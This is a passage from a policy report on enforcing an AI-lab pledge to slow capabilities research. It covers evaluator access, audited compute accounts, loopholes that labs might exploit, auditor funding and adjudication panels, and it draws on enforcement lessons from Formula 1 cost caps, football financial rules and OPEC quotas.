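Even with good access, METR could not measure precisely how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If a pledge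 had capped the increase at 1.5 times, METR could not have shown whether Anthropic had broken it. Embedded evaluators are better placed to find out whether anyone used a particular model before a particular date.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own area to study. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues had started using a model on day 20 of a 60-day wait,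 Apollo could investigate, but it would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as logs, before it could publish the claim.

Evaluators invited by a lab also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices were reasonable for a pilot, but signatories to a shared pledge need comparisons to be assured that the others are keeping it.

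Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at the labs, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its regulator. A pledge can address the last objection by making it a breach to end an evaluator's access early, since anyone can prove the date access stopped.

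### Accounting for computing power

Six people cannot watch every chip. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose regular, audited accounts of how each lab uses its computing power. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains the appeal of this approach: computing power is measurable, and only a few companies have very much of it. The accounts would take four steps:

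1. **Logging.** The lab records every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs carry their code and data. When staff use a model internally, the entry also names the model and points to any AI research jobs it launched.
2. **Classification.** The lab converts different chips into a common unit. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves capabilities counts even if it also helps safety. The lab estimates separately how much of its computing power sat idle.
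3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the lab publishes the shares, its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes some 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's (2026) example of a lab under no limit, 66% of computing power goes to capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds back into training. In a newsletter version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, though they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. Labs can at least produce accounts of how they allocate computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development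 inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of the company's allocation.

Complete logs would also expose a breach of the waiting period. If the new model launched a research job on day 20, the log entry would show the model, the time and the job. To hide the breach, the lab would have to leave out or falsify the entry, which is much harder to explain away as a misunderstanding.

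The random sample can catch mislabelled work. Suppose 10% of the computing power in the supposedly harmless projects really goes to capabilities research. A sample of 30 includes at least one such project with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If a reader recognises a disguised project one time in five, the chance of catching one falls to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. After four disclosures, about two months, it reaches 91%. This assumes that readers recognise each disguised project independently of the others, but a lab that found a good disguise would keep using it, which would lower the chance of detection.

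Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the accounts in documents where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial filings. Each lab would also state that it was not using the main loopholes. An enforcer could then punish a false statement even if the pledge had no legal force.

### What a 6% error means for a 15% limit

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even then. In the one-line summary of this argument, the figure has no stated base. It could mean six percentage points of all the lab's computing power, or 6% of the capabilities share that the lab reports. The difference is large:

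| | Six points of all computing power | 6% of the reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real share behind a report of 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Report that proves a breach | Above 21% | Above about 16% |
| Report that proves compliance | 9% or less | About 14.1% or less |

If the error is six percentage points, a lab could do 40% more capabilities research than the pledge allows and no one could prove it. To ensure that real use stayed below 15%, the enforcer would have to set the limit at 9%, which would deny an honest lab two-fifths of its allowance. A better rule would penalise reports above 21% and order a closer audit of those between 15% and 21%. If the error is instead 6% of the reported share, the margin hardly matters. Signatories would need to settle which kind of error the auditor can guarantee before agreeing on a limit.

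### Ways round a limit

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides proposals for slowing AI into input limits (such as caps on computing power), safety standards that a lab must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. Leicht writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also "seem fairly easy to game". Chip-hours are easy to count, but a lab has a good deal of control over how they are categorized and whose accounts they appear in.

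The simplest way to cheat is to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Most research mixes the two, and a lab knows far more about its projects than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would avoid disputes over labels by requiring labs to publish the code and results of any work that counts towards a minimum for safety research. A lab that passed off capabilities work as safety research would then fund it alone and share the benefit with its rivals. But researchers might keep the lab's best methods out of their safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of computing power and raise it to perhaps 25% if the system worked. Even honest safety research can speed up capabilities. The group's model assumes that a lab openly spends 5% of its computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety, and that the safety work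 advances capabilities as much as another 5% would.

A lab can also move work to a partner. It might have the partner generate training data with the lab's public model and send it back, so that the lab's accounts would show only an ordinary customer. Outside computing power and misclassified work are among the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, because a lab can use them without explicit deception. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A pledge should also count any computing power that a lab rents or commissions elsewhere.

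A lab that expects a limit to start in January can stockpile by generating large amounts of training data in December and using it later. An enforcer could reduce the gain by counting the computing power that produced the data toward the limit for the period when the lab trains on it.

A limit set as a share of computing power also loosens as the lab grows. A 15% limit allows twice as much research with two million chips as with one million, so a pledge meant to slow progress also needs a ceiling in chip-hours. The idle category needs checking too, because in Dean and Larsen's example it holds 7% of computing power, almost half the size of a 15% allowance.

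The waiting period has a similar weakness, because it starts when training ends and the lab decides when that is. The lab could prolong training for months while using an unfinished copy of the model to help build the next one. The pledge should therefore cover every saved copy and start the waiting period from a date in the logs. Labs could also exploit exceptions to the pledge. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop these if they were too easy to exploit.

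### Who pays the auditor

A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to find fewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework", but these auditors may also be lenient if they need the companies' business.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That is hard to reconcile with a large commercial partnership. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR is funded by donations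 and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a large amount of free access to their models. Donations may not be enough to fund permanent teams in every frontier lab.

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that were required to have pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that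 a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from the effect of repeat measurements. Bond ratings allow a cleaner comparison. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the early 1970s, when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose too.

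Labs could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund. An independent body would use the fund to assign auditors and pay for repeat checks. This should work well for chip-hours and dates, which a second team can check. It would help less with judgements, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether safeguards are adequate. There are also few qualified auditors, and some have already worked with the labs they would audit.

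### Who decides

An auditor's finding is evidence, but someone still has to rule on whether it shows a breach. The main candidates for that role differ in how fast they can act and how much they stand to gain from the ruling.

| Judge | Advantages | Drawbacks | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of other signatories | Knows the technology and costs little | Rivals gain if the accused lab loses, and may excuse conduct they share | Needs an outside body to be credible |
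| The lab's hired auditor | Fast, and already has the evidence | Judges its own findings and may want to keep the client | To a panel |
| Standing independent panel | Has no commercial stake and can build up consistent rulings | Signatories must agree on members and funding in advance | To different panel members |
| Arbitration | Binding by contract, and courts will enforce the award | Often confidential, so other labs learn little from it | Courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds |
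| Government agency | Can compel evidence and punish without the lab's consent | Needs legal powers, and the government may be the lab's customer | To the courts, often slowly |

A standing panel, backed by an arbitration clause that makes its rulings binding, looks like the best choice for a voluntary pledge. Some sports already use independent panels for spending-cap cases. The auditor can establish the facts, so the panel can focus on disputes about what the rule means.

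The standard of proof affects honest labs as well as cheats. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier example, a judge who punished 50% of labs that breached and 10% of labs that complied needed a $5 billion fine to cancel a $2 billion gain. If a stricter standard lowered those rates to 40% and 2%, the fine needed would rise only to $5.3 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.38), while a compliant lab's expected loss in each waiting period would fall from $0.5 billion to about $0.1 billion. More labs might sign on those terms. But if the standard were so strict that the panel punished only 10% of breaches and no compliant labs, the fine would have to be $20 billion.

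When only the lab holds the records, it should bear the burden of proof. If the logs for a disputed week are missing, the lab should have to show what its chips were doing, because otherwise it could protect itself by deleting the logs. In return, it should see the evidence against it and have a chance to answer, though the panel may need to conceal which employee reported the breach.

Speed matters because a lab can use its illicit lead while the case continues. If the waiting period is 60 days, the panel might allow 10 days for the lab's reply, 20 for a decision and 20 for an appeal, or 50 in all. Any deadline for bringing a case should run from the discovery of the breach, so that a lab gains nothing by hiding it longer.

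An appeal panel can save time by checking whether the first panel applied the rule correctly, without hearing all the technical evidence again. A forced delay should start at the first ruling, or the lab will appeal just to postpone it. A lab that wins its appeal can recover a fine if an independent party holds the money until the appeal ends, but it cannot recover the days lost to a delay. A panel should therefore require stronger proof to order a delay than to order a fine.

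## Penalties on competitive standing: lessons from sports spending caps

Many sports leagues limit their members' spending, and several punish overspending by making the offender less likely to win. These penalties on competitive standing suit rivals that value winning more than money, as frontier labs probably do. A spending cap also resembles a limit on computing power, because in both cases the competitors know far more than the enforcer about where their resources went.

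### How Formula 1 enforces its cost cap

Formula 1, the top class of motor racing, has capped teams' yearly spending since 2021. Barretto (2026) writes in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* that the cap is meant to make the championship more competitive and keep teams financially stable. The 2026 cap is $215 million for a season of up to 24 races. It excludes marketing, drivers' pay and the pay of each team's three other highest-paid people.

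The current rules are in FIA's *Section D* (2026), issued by the sport's governing body. A team accepts the cap and the penalties simply by taking part in the championship. Enforcement has four stages:

1. **Reporting.** Each team files interim and full-year figures. Its principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director all sign declarations that the figures are accurate. The team must keep its records, including emails, for five reporting periods.
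2. **Audit.** The firm that audits the team's annual accounts also assesses its full-year cost cap return.
3. **Review.** An FIA office called the Cost Cap Administration checks the returns. It can hire its own auditors and compare figures to find anomalies.
4. **Settlement or hearing.** The office can settle smaller cases. A panel of independent judges hears the rest, and either side can appeal to motorsport's final appeal court.

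The size of an overspend determines who handles the case and how severe the penalty can be.

| Breach | What counts | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Inaccurate or late information, or failure to cooperate | Settlement or panel | Usually a fine |
| Minor overspend | Less than 2% over the cap | Settlement or panel | A fine, plus any suitable minor sporting penalty |
| Non-submission | No complete return by the final deadline | Panel | Loss of team championship points, and possibly more |
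| Material overspend | 2% or more over the cap | Panel | Loss of team championship points, a fine and any other suitable sporting penalty |

The minor sporting penalties are a public reprimand, loss of championship points, a ban from parts of a race weekend other than the race, less testing, and a lower cost cap in later years. For a material overspend, the panel can also suspend a team from whole races or exclude it from the championship. The panel deducts any points from the season in which the team overspent, so it can change who won a title.

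A team that settles must admit the breach, disclose everything about it, pay the costs of the investigation and give up its right to appeal, and the FIA publishes a summary. In return, the team keeps its points, which a settlement cannot take away. Settling is therefore attractive to a team that fears losing a title, and it saves the FIA a long case.

Labs could copy one of the smaller provisions, which lets a team's finance chief ask the Cost Cap Administration how a rule applies. The office then sends a summary of the question and its answer to every other team. If a lab could ask whether a project counted as capabilities research, and all the signatories saw the answer, fewer disputes would reach a panel.

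### Red Bull's overspend in 2021

In the first year of Formula 1's cost cap, Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the drivers' championship at the last race of the season. The team reported costs of £114.3 million against a limit of £118.0 million. The FIA found that the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million, on items from catering to staff bonuses (*RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32*, 2022). The corrected total was £1.864 million, or 1.6%, over the cap. If Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been £432,652, or 0.37%. The FIA found no evidence that the team had acted dishonestly or concealed anything.

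The FIA announced Red Bull's breach of the spending cap on 10 October 2022, the day after Verstappen won his 2022 title, according to Formula 1. The FIA settled with the team 16 days later. McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, had written to the FIA that a financial breach "constitutes cheating". BreakingNews.ie (2022) reported that the settlement allowed Red Bull to avoid a hearing at which the team might have lost points and Verstappen might have lost his 2021 title.

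Red Bull paid a fine of $7 million, about three times the overspend. Fines do not count towards the cap, so the payment did not reduce its racing budget. The team also lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing for 12 months. Formula 1 already gives successful teams less testing. The champion gets 70% of a standard allowance, and each place further down the table adds five percentage points. The penalty took Red Bull from 70% to 63%. Hughes converts these percentages into wind-tunnel runs in *Can we conclude that Red Bull’s restrictions and penalty haven’t worked?*. Being champion had already reduced Red Bull's allowance by 96 runs, from the standard 320 to 224, and the penalty reduced it by another 22, to 202.

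Over those 12 months the team won 19 of 21 races (RaceFans, 2023) and took the 2023 team championship with six rounds to spare. Its principal, Christian Horner, said the penalty had helped to "focus" minds (Autosport, *Red Bull*, 2023). But Hughes found that the team's qualifying advantage over the next-fastest car shrank during 2023, from 0.281% in the first 11 races to 0.069% in the next ten.

The penalty may have done more damage in 2024, because it was in force while Red Bull designed that year's car. The team started the season well ahead but lost its advantage from May. Verstappen still won the drivers' title, but McLaren won the team championship and Red Bull came third. Sky Sports' *Has reigning world champions' 2021 cost cap penalty brought 2024 F1 field* (2024) suggests wind-tunnel limits as one explanation, but notes that teams tend to converge when the technical rules stay the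 same. Hughes had predicted that the 2024 car would probably not suffer, since a good basic concept matters more than extra testing. Nobody can separate the effect of the 22 lost runs from these other factors. If the penalty did deprive Red Bull of a championship, it did so three years after the overspend.

### Whether the penalty deterred anyone

No team exceeded the cap in 2022, 2023 or 2024. Autosport's *How Formula 1 teams have learned to live with the cost cap* reports only paperwork breaches for those years, including fines of $600,000 for Honda and $400,000 for Renault. The penalties may have deterred overspending, but the teams had also learned a complicated set of rules, and the FIA was inspecting them more closely. Horner told RaceFans that its 2023 inspection had been "a full colonoscopy". Teams may also have become better at hiding their spending. Motor Sport Magazine's *What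 is Formula 1's cost cap?* mentions private suspicions in the paddock that some still use loopholes to develop their cars outside the cap.

The latest results, published on 25 November 2026, include the second overspend in the cap's history. Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* gives the excess as £627,000, or 0.48%. Williams had reorganised its companies and moved nearly 2,000 supplier contracts between them. It classed the work as legal and financial, which the cap excludes, but the FIA classed it as procurement, which counts towards the cap. The FIA found that Williams had neither gained nor sought an advantage. It imposed an undisclosed fine and cut the team's testing by 1.5% for 12 months. Alpine paid a fine for a procedural breach, and the other nine teams complied.

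Williams's principal, James Vowles, called the testing cut "small beans". *Williams' £627,000 F1 Cost Cap Breach* (Stanton, 2026) reports his estimate that a 5% change in testing is worth roughly one place on the grid. Red Bull had lost about 6% of its testing for each 1% of overspend, while Williams lost about 3%. The FIA has room to reward good faith, but a team cannot predict the penalty for a breach.

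Both overspends looked like accounting errors, so the record contains little evidence about teams that deliberately cheat and accept the consequences. But it shows that rivals will keep competing under a shared limit for years if they believe someone is checking it. The checking is slow, with the FIA's review taking seven months for the 2024 season and eight for 2025, by which time the next season was nearly over (FIA, 2025).

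### Football, rugby and basketball

Other leagues have dealt with larger and more deliberate breaches. In the table below, the delay runs from the end of the accounting period to the penalty, except in the basketball case, where it runs from the secret promise.

| Case | Excess | Penalty | Delay | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everton, football, three years to 2022 | £19.5 million over a £105 million limit on losses | 10 points | 17 months | Cut to 6 on appeal |
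| Everton, three years to 2023 | £16.6 million over the same limit | 2 points | 9 months | None; the club withdrew its appeal |
| Nottingham Forest, football, three years to 2023 | £34.5 million over a £61 million limit on losses | 4 points | 9 months | None; the appeal failed |
| Manchester City, football, 2009 to 2018 | More than £900 million in inflated revenue and hidden costs | Not yet decided | Over 8 years so far | Appeal pending |
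| Saracens, rugby, 2016 to 2019 | About £2.1 million in all, over a cap of about £7 million a year | 35 points and a £5.4 million fine, then relegation | 5 months for the last season, over 2 years for the first | None; the club did not appeal |
| Minnesota Timberwolves, basketball, 1999 | Secret promise of a contract worth up to $86 million | Five first-round draft picks and a $3.5 million fine | 21 months | League gave back two picks |

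Everton's first case shows how a late penalty can fail to help the rival that the breach harmed. In the 2021–22 season Everton finished with 39 points and stayed in the Premier League, while Burnley finished with 35 and were relegated. A six-point deduction that season would have relegated Everton instead. The deduction came in 2023–24, when Everton stayed up despite it and Burnley gained nothing from it. Formula 1's rules avoid this problem by changing the results of the season in which the breach occurred, but those results then remain uncertain until the accounts have been checked.

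The Everton appeal succeeded partly because the original commission had given too little weight to penalties under comparable rules. The league had no fixed scale of penalties. In Forest's case, a commission started from a six-point deduction and reduced it by two because the club admitted the breach early and cooperated. Forest also argued that it had delayed selling a player past the accounting deadline to get a better price. The commission rejected this excuse. A panel dealing with labs should expect similar arguments, such as a lab's claim that it broke a waiting period because stopping would have wasted an expensive experiment.

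Premier League clubs have since replaced the limit on losses. From the 2026–27 season, a club may spend up to 85% of its football revenue, including net profit from player sales, on its squad. It can draw on an extra allowance if it pays a levy, but it loses points if it overspends after using up that allowance. The deduction is reportedly six points plus one for every £6.5 million of excess, which would let a club calculate its penalty before it spends the money.

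The Manchester City case is the most serious. The Premier League opened its investigation in December 2018 and brought charges in February 2023. In September 2026 an independent commission found that the club had used sham contracts over nine seasons. Sponsors paid only part of the fees in their contracts, and the club's owner secretly supplied the rest. It also found that City had misled its auditors and made "concerted efforts" to frustrate the investigation. The club denies wrongdoing and accuses the commission of errors of law, principle and fact (Brown, *Manchester City to appeal after commission finds financial breaches*, 2026). An appeal board will hear the case shortly and should decide it in the new year (Premier League, *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City*, 2026). The commission will consider the penalty at a separate hearing.

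City won the league three times during those nine seasons. A rule-breaker that hides its conduct and contests every step can evidently delay a penalty for longer than the race between AI labs may last. Red Bull's case took 16 days from announcement to settlement, but only because the team cooperated.

Saracens received a much heavier punishment for a far smaller sum. Its owner had invested in property with players, and the club did not declare these investments as pay. When the club could not show that it would comply in 2019–20 either, the league relegated it. Saracens kept its 2018 and 2019 titles, both won by beating Exeter in the final, so again the rival that lost out received nothing.

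Routine financial accounts did not expose the worst of these cases. The investigation into City opened a month after *Der Spiegel* began publishing leaked emails from the club, newspaper reports prompted the Saracens inquiry, and the Timberwolves' secret promise came out in a lawsuit between two agents.

### What leagues have that labs lack

A league can impose these penalties because it keeps the table, awards the title and decides who may enter. A club cannot ignore a points deduction, since the points exist only in the league's table. Frontier labs compete for customers, staff and investors, and no organiser can take revenue or staff from a lab the way a league deducts points.

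An enforcer could restrict only the inputs to competition between labs, chiefly time and computing power. A penalty on a lab would therefore be more like Red Bull's testing cut than Everton's points deduction, and the testing cut's effect is the hardest to demonstrate. The closest equivalent to stripping a title would be an order to stop using, or delete, a model that a lab built in breach. The US Federal Trade Commission set some precedent for this in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. But researchers would remember what they had learned from a deleted model, and a lab would fight hard to keep a model its customers relied on.

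Leagues also rely on audited accounts in a common format. Labs do not yet publish comparable accounts of their computing power, though the logging and audit proposals described earlier would supply them. The City findings are a warning that accounts are of limited use if a member deceives the auditor as well.

Consent is easier to arrange. Racing teams agree to the penalties when they enter, and labs could do the same by contract when they join a pledge. But consent lasts only as long as membership. Leagues have a further advantage here, because a team that leaves Formula 1 has no equally valuable championship to join. In 2022 the PGA Tour, the main American golf circuit, suspended players who joined a Saudi-funded rival. Many went anyway because the rival paid them very well. A lab that left a pledge would keep its models, its customers and most of its staff, so the contract would need to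 keep a penalty in force after the lab leaves.

### Three equivalents for labs

**A longer waiting period.** The rate worked out earlier is 2.5 days lost for each day gained. A lab that cut a 60-day wait short by 40 days would therefore have to wait an extra 100 days with its next model, or 160 days in all.

The lab could easily escape the penalty by training a small, useless model, letting it sit idle for 160 days, and using the model it cared about after the normal 60. Formula 1 avoids this problem by cutting a team's testing for a fixed 12 months, whatever the team is building. A pledge could similarly ban the lab from doing AI research with any model more capable than its current best until the penalty ends.

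The next model may also be more useful to the lab than the last. Suppose the model it used early made its research 1.5 times as fast, while the next one would make it twice as fast. Forty days of early use then gained the lab 20 days of progress at the old speed, but a 100-day wait for the next model would lose it 100. If there is a 40% chance that the penalty will be imposed and still have an effect, the expected loss is 40 days, twice the gain, so an extra wait of 50 days would be enough to cancel the gain. An enforcer that ignores the difference between the models will punish too heavily when AI research is speeding up.

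A delayed release is a penalty that is easy to monitor, and it fits a lab that released a model before finishing the tests it had promised. During the delay, however, the lab could keep using the model internally. It might even do more research than before, using chips that would otherwise have served customers. The delay therefore needs to be paired with a limit on research computing.

The closest equivalent to a cut in wind-tunnel time is a cut in the share of computing power a lab may spend on capabilities research. Suppose labs have agreed to spend at most 15% of their computing power on this research, and one of them spends 21% for 90 days. Its excess is 6 points × 90 days, or 540 point-days. A penalty of 2.5 times the excess would be 1,350 point-days, or 3.7 points over a year, so the lab's limit would fall from 15% to 11.3% for 12 months. A 10% cut like Red Bull's would lower the limit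 only to 13.5%. Over a year, that would recover about 548 point-days, roughly the original excess, so it would deter a lab only if detection were almost certain.

If the 6% error in the accounts means six percentage points, nobody could verify the cut from 15% to 11.3%, but an error of 6% of the reported share would be small enough not to hide it. Like the original limit, the reduced one needs a ceiling in chip-hours.

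How much a cut in research computing would hurt a lab is uncertain. Red Bull coped well with fewer tests because it already had a good design. A lab with a promising method might do the same, while a lab still searching for one would be set back by every experiment it lost. The penalty could therefore be mildest for the leading lab, whose breach the other labs have most reason to fear.

### Objections and replies

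Labs could set up a body by contract to enforce these penalties, even though no organiser currently oversees their competition. Premier League clubs have a similar arrangement, in which they approve the league's rules and leave the verdicts to independent commissions. The labs' body would have less power than a league because it would have no titles or broadcasting money to withhold, and it would depend on courts or on money the labs had deposited in advance. Agreed delays also raise questions of competition law, which a later section discusses.

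A more serious difficulty is that outsiders gain when a signatory is held back. Horner complained that Red Bull's testing cut "gives an advantage to our competitors", but those competitors were all subject to the same cap, whereas the Accord does not bind outsiders. How much this matters depends on the lab's lead over outsiders. A 100-day penalty would leave a lab in front if it were nine months ahead of the nearest outsider, but not if it were two months ahead, although other signatories might still lead. An enforcer could limit the delay to part of the lab's lead and impose the rest of the penalty as a fine. That would weaken the penalty when the race was closest, and a government that feared foreign competition might still block even the shorter delay.

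Delaying a better model also harms customers. The FIA restricted Red Bull's development but let the team race, so spectators did not miss out. Similarly, cutting a lab's research computing harms customers less than delaying a release, at least in the short run.

Finally, the lab that has to wait may be the safer one. A careful lab that reports its own mistakes is easier to catch than a secretive rival, and delaying it could give the lead to a company that takes more risks. The panel should still penalize the careful lab, because every lab can claim to be safer than the others, and a pledge with that exception would bind nobody. But the panel can narrow the penalty. Safety research, security fixes and the testing of existing models should be exempt from any cut, and an auditor should check what the lab counts as exempt. If independent evaluators find that a particular delay would increase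 the danger, the panel could replace it with a fine.

A delayed lab may also take more risks to catch up. Formula 1's panel can add enhanced monitoring to any penalty. A panel for labs should do so whenever it orders a delay, and the extra evaluators should be in place before the delay begins.

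## Retaliation and repayment: lessons from OPEC and price-fixing cartels

AI labs have no organiser above them that can deduct points or cancel a title. Neither do oil-exporting states, and companies that secretly fix prices can hardly ask a court to enforce their agreement. In both cases, members have had to punish cheats themselves, mostly through retaliation or repayment.

### How OPEC sets and checks its quotas

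OPEC's members have the same collective-action problem as the labs. They all benefit when limits on output raise the price of oil, but each gains by pumping more than its own limit allows. OPEC has set quotas for its members since 1982, and since 2016 it has coordinated output with other exporters, including Russia and Kazakhstan, in a wider group called OPEC+. Ministers decide by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

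A country that exceeds its quota has an incentive to under-report its output, so OPEC averages estimates from outside firms such as trade publications and consultancies, which it calls secondary sources. Ministers choose these sources and have dropped some, including the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 2022. The estimates can differ widely. According to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), OPEC's sources put the output of the United Arab Emirates in September 2026 at 3.917 million barrels a day, while the IEA expected 4.4 million. The country had left OPEC by then, but if its last quota had still applied, its excess would have been 470,000 barrels a day by OPEC's estimate and about twice that by the IEA's.

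A committee of ministers reviews the figures, but it cannot fine an offender and holds no deposit that it could keep. It can only press the offender to do better.

The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in 2014 that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Its nine main members produced 10% more than their quotas on average, and changes in the quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in their production. After allowing for wealth, investment risk and other factors, Colgan found no sign that members extracted their oil more slowly than other countries. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that failing to detect an effect with 90% confidence does not show that there is none. He added that membership might discourage investment in ways Colgan's method would miss.

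Colgan's figures on cheating are harder to dispute. Dibooglu and AlGudhea's *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* also found that most members overproduce in the medium to long run, whether prices are rising or falling. The record has improved since. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) puts the combined excess of six countries at an average of 252,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025, a little over 1% of their quotas.

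### Saudi Arabia's price wars

In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia supported the oil price almost alone. As other OPEC members overproduced and offered secret discounts, it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 2.5 million in August 1985. Then it stopped supporting the price, offered buyers terms that guaranteed their refining profits, and roughly doubled its production. The price fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $12 the following July.

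The overproducers lost heavily, but so did Texas oil companies and banks, the Soviet Union, and Saudi Arabia itself, whose revenue fell even though it sold far more oil. In December 1986 OPEC agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18. Members soon exceeded those quotas as well.

The second price war started with a disagreement over a new limit. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia refused to join a further cut of 1.5 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia cut its prices the next day and raised output from about 9.7 million barrels a day in February to more than 11.5 million in April. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $50 to below $20 in under seven weeks, although the pandemic probably caused most of that fall. American shale producers, who had no part in the quarrel, were among the worst hit. On 12 April the group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels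 a day, far more than the cut Russia had rejected.

Retaliation brought the members back to negotiations both times, after more than a year the first time and about five weeks the second. There is little evidence that it made them keep to their quotas afterwards. In spring 2025 OPEC+ began raising output faster than planned, and Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia wanted this partly to punish Iraq and Kazakhstan for overproducing. Argus Media found that by September Iraq's compliance had improved but Kazakhstan's had worsened.

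### Overproducers that promise to cut later

OPEC+ adopted a gentler method in June 2020. A country that exceeds its quota promises to produce below its quota in later months until it has made up the excess. Since 2024 the OPEC secretariat has published these promises as monthly schedules.

The table shows how much Iraq and Kazakhstan still owed on four dates. The figures come from Xinhua's *OPEC gets new overproduction compensation plans from Iraq, Kazakhstan* (2024), S&P Global, Argus Media and Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026). Each figure is a sum of monthly amounts, so a country could repay a debt of 1 million by producing 1 million barrels a day below quota for one month, or 100,000 below for ten.

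| Schedule | Iraq owed | Kazakhstan owed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 1.44 million | 0.70 million |
| April 2025 | 1.93 million | 1.30 million |
| September 2025 | 1.40 million | 2.63 million |
| February 2026 | 0.61 million | 3.49 million |

Iraq made up for about two-thirds of its past overproduction in ten months. This was easier because the group was raising everyone's quotas. Iraq's quota rose by about 270,000 barrels a day during 2025, roughly twice the cut it had promised for each month, so it could make the cuts and still pump more than before. Saudi Arabia, which had overproduced much less, made up for all of it.

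The overproduction that Kazakhstan had to make up for grew fivefold. Foreign companies led by Chevron had just expanded the country's largest oil field, and the government said it could not order them to cut back. Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan's September 2025 schedule left about 97% of the make-up cuts to the first half of 2026. By January, Kazakhstan planned to cut 669,000 barrels a day in June, according to Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026). That was 43% of its quota at the time, which was 1.569 million barrels a day.

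The group has also extended the repayment deadline. In December 2024 it gave the overproducers until June 2026, and TASS's *OPEC+ to compensate for overproduction until end of 2026* reports that in June the group gave them another six months. On 1 November the seven countries involved restated their commitment to "full conformity", but their statement, as reprinted in Lee's *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels* (2026), contains nothing about repayment.

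Outside estimates showed month after month that Kazakhstan was overproducing, and Kazakhstan accepted that it owed production cuts to make up for it. Repayment failed because Kazakhstan set its own schedule for the cuts, postponed nearly all of them, and faced no penalty when it missed one.

### Members that would rather leave

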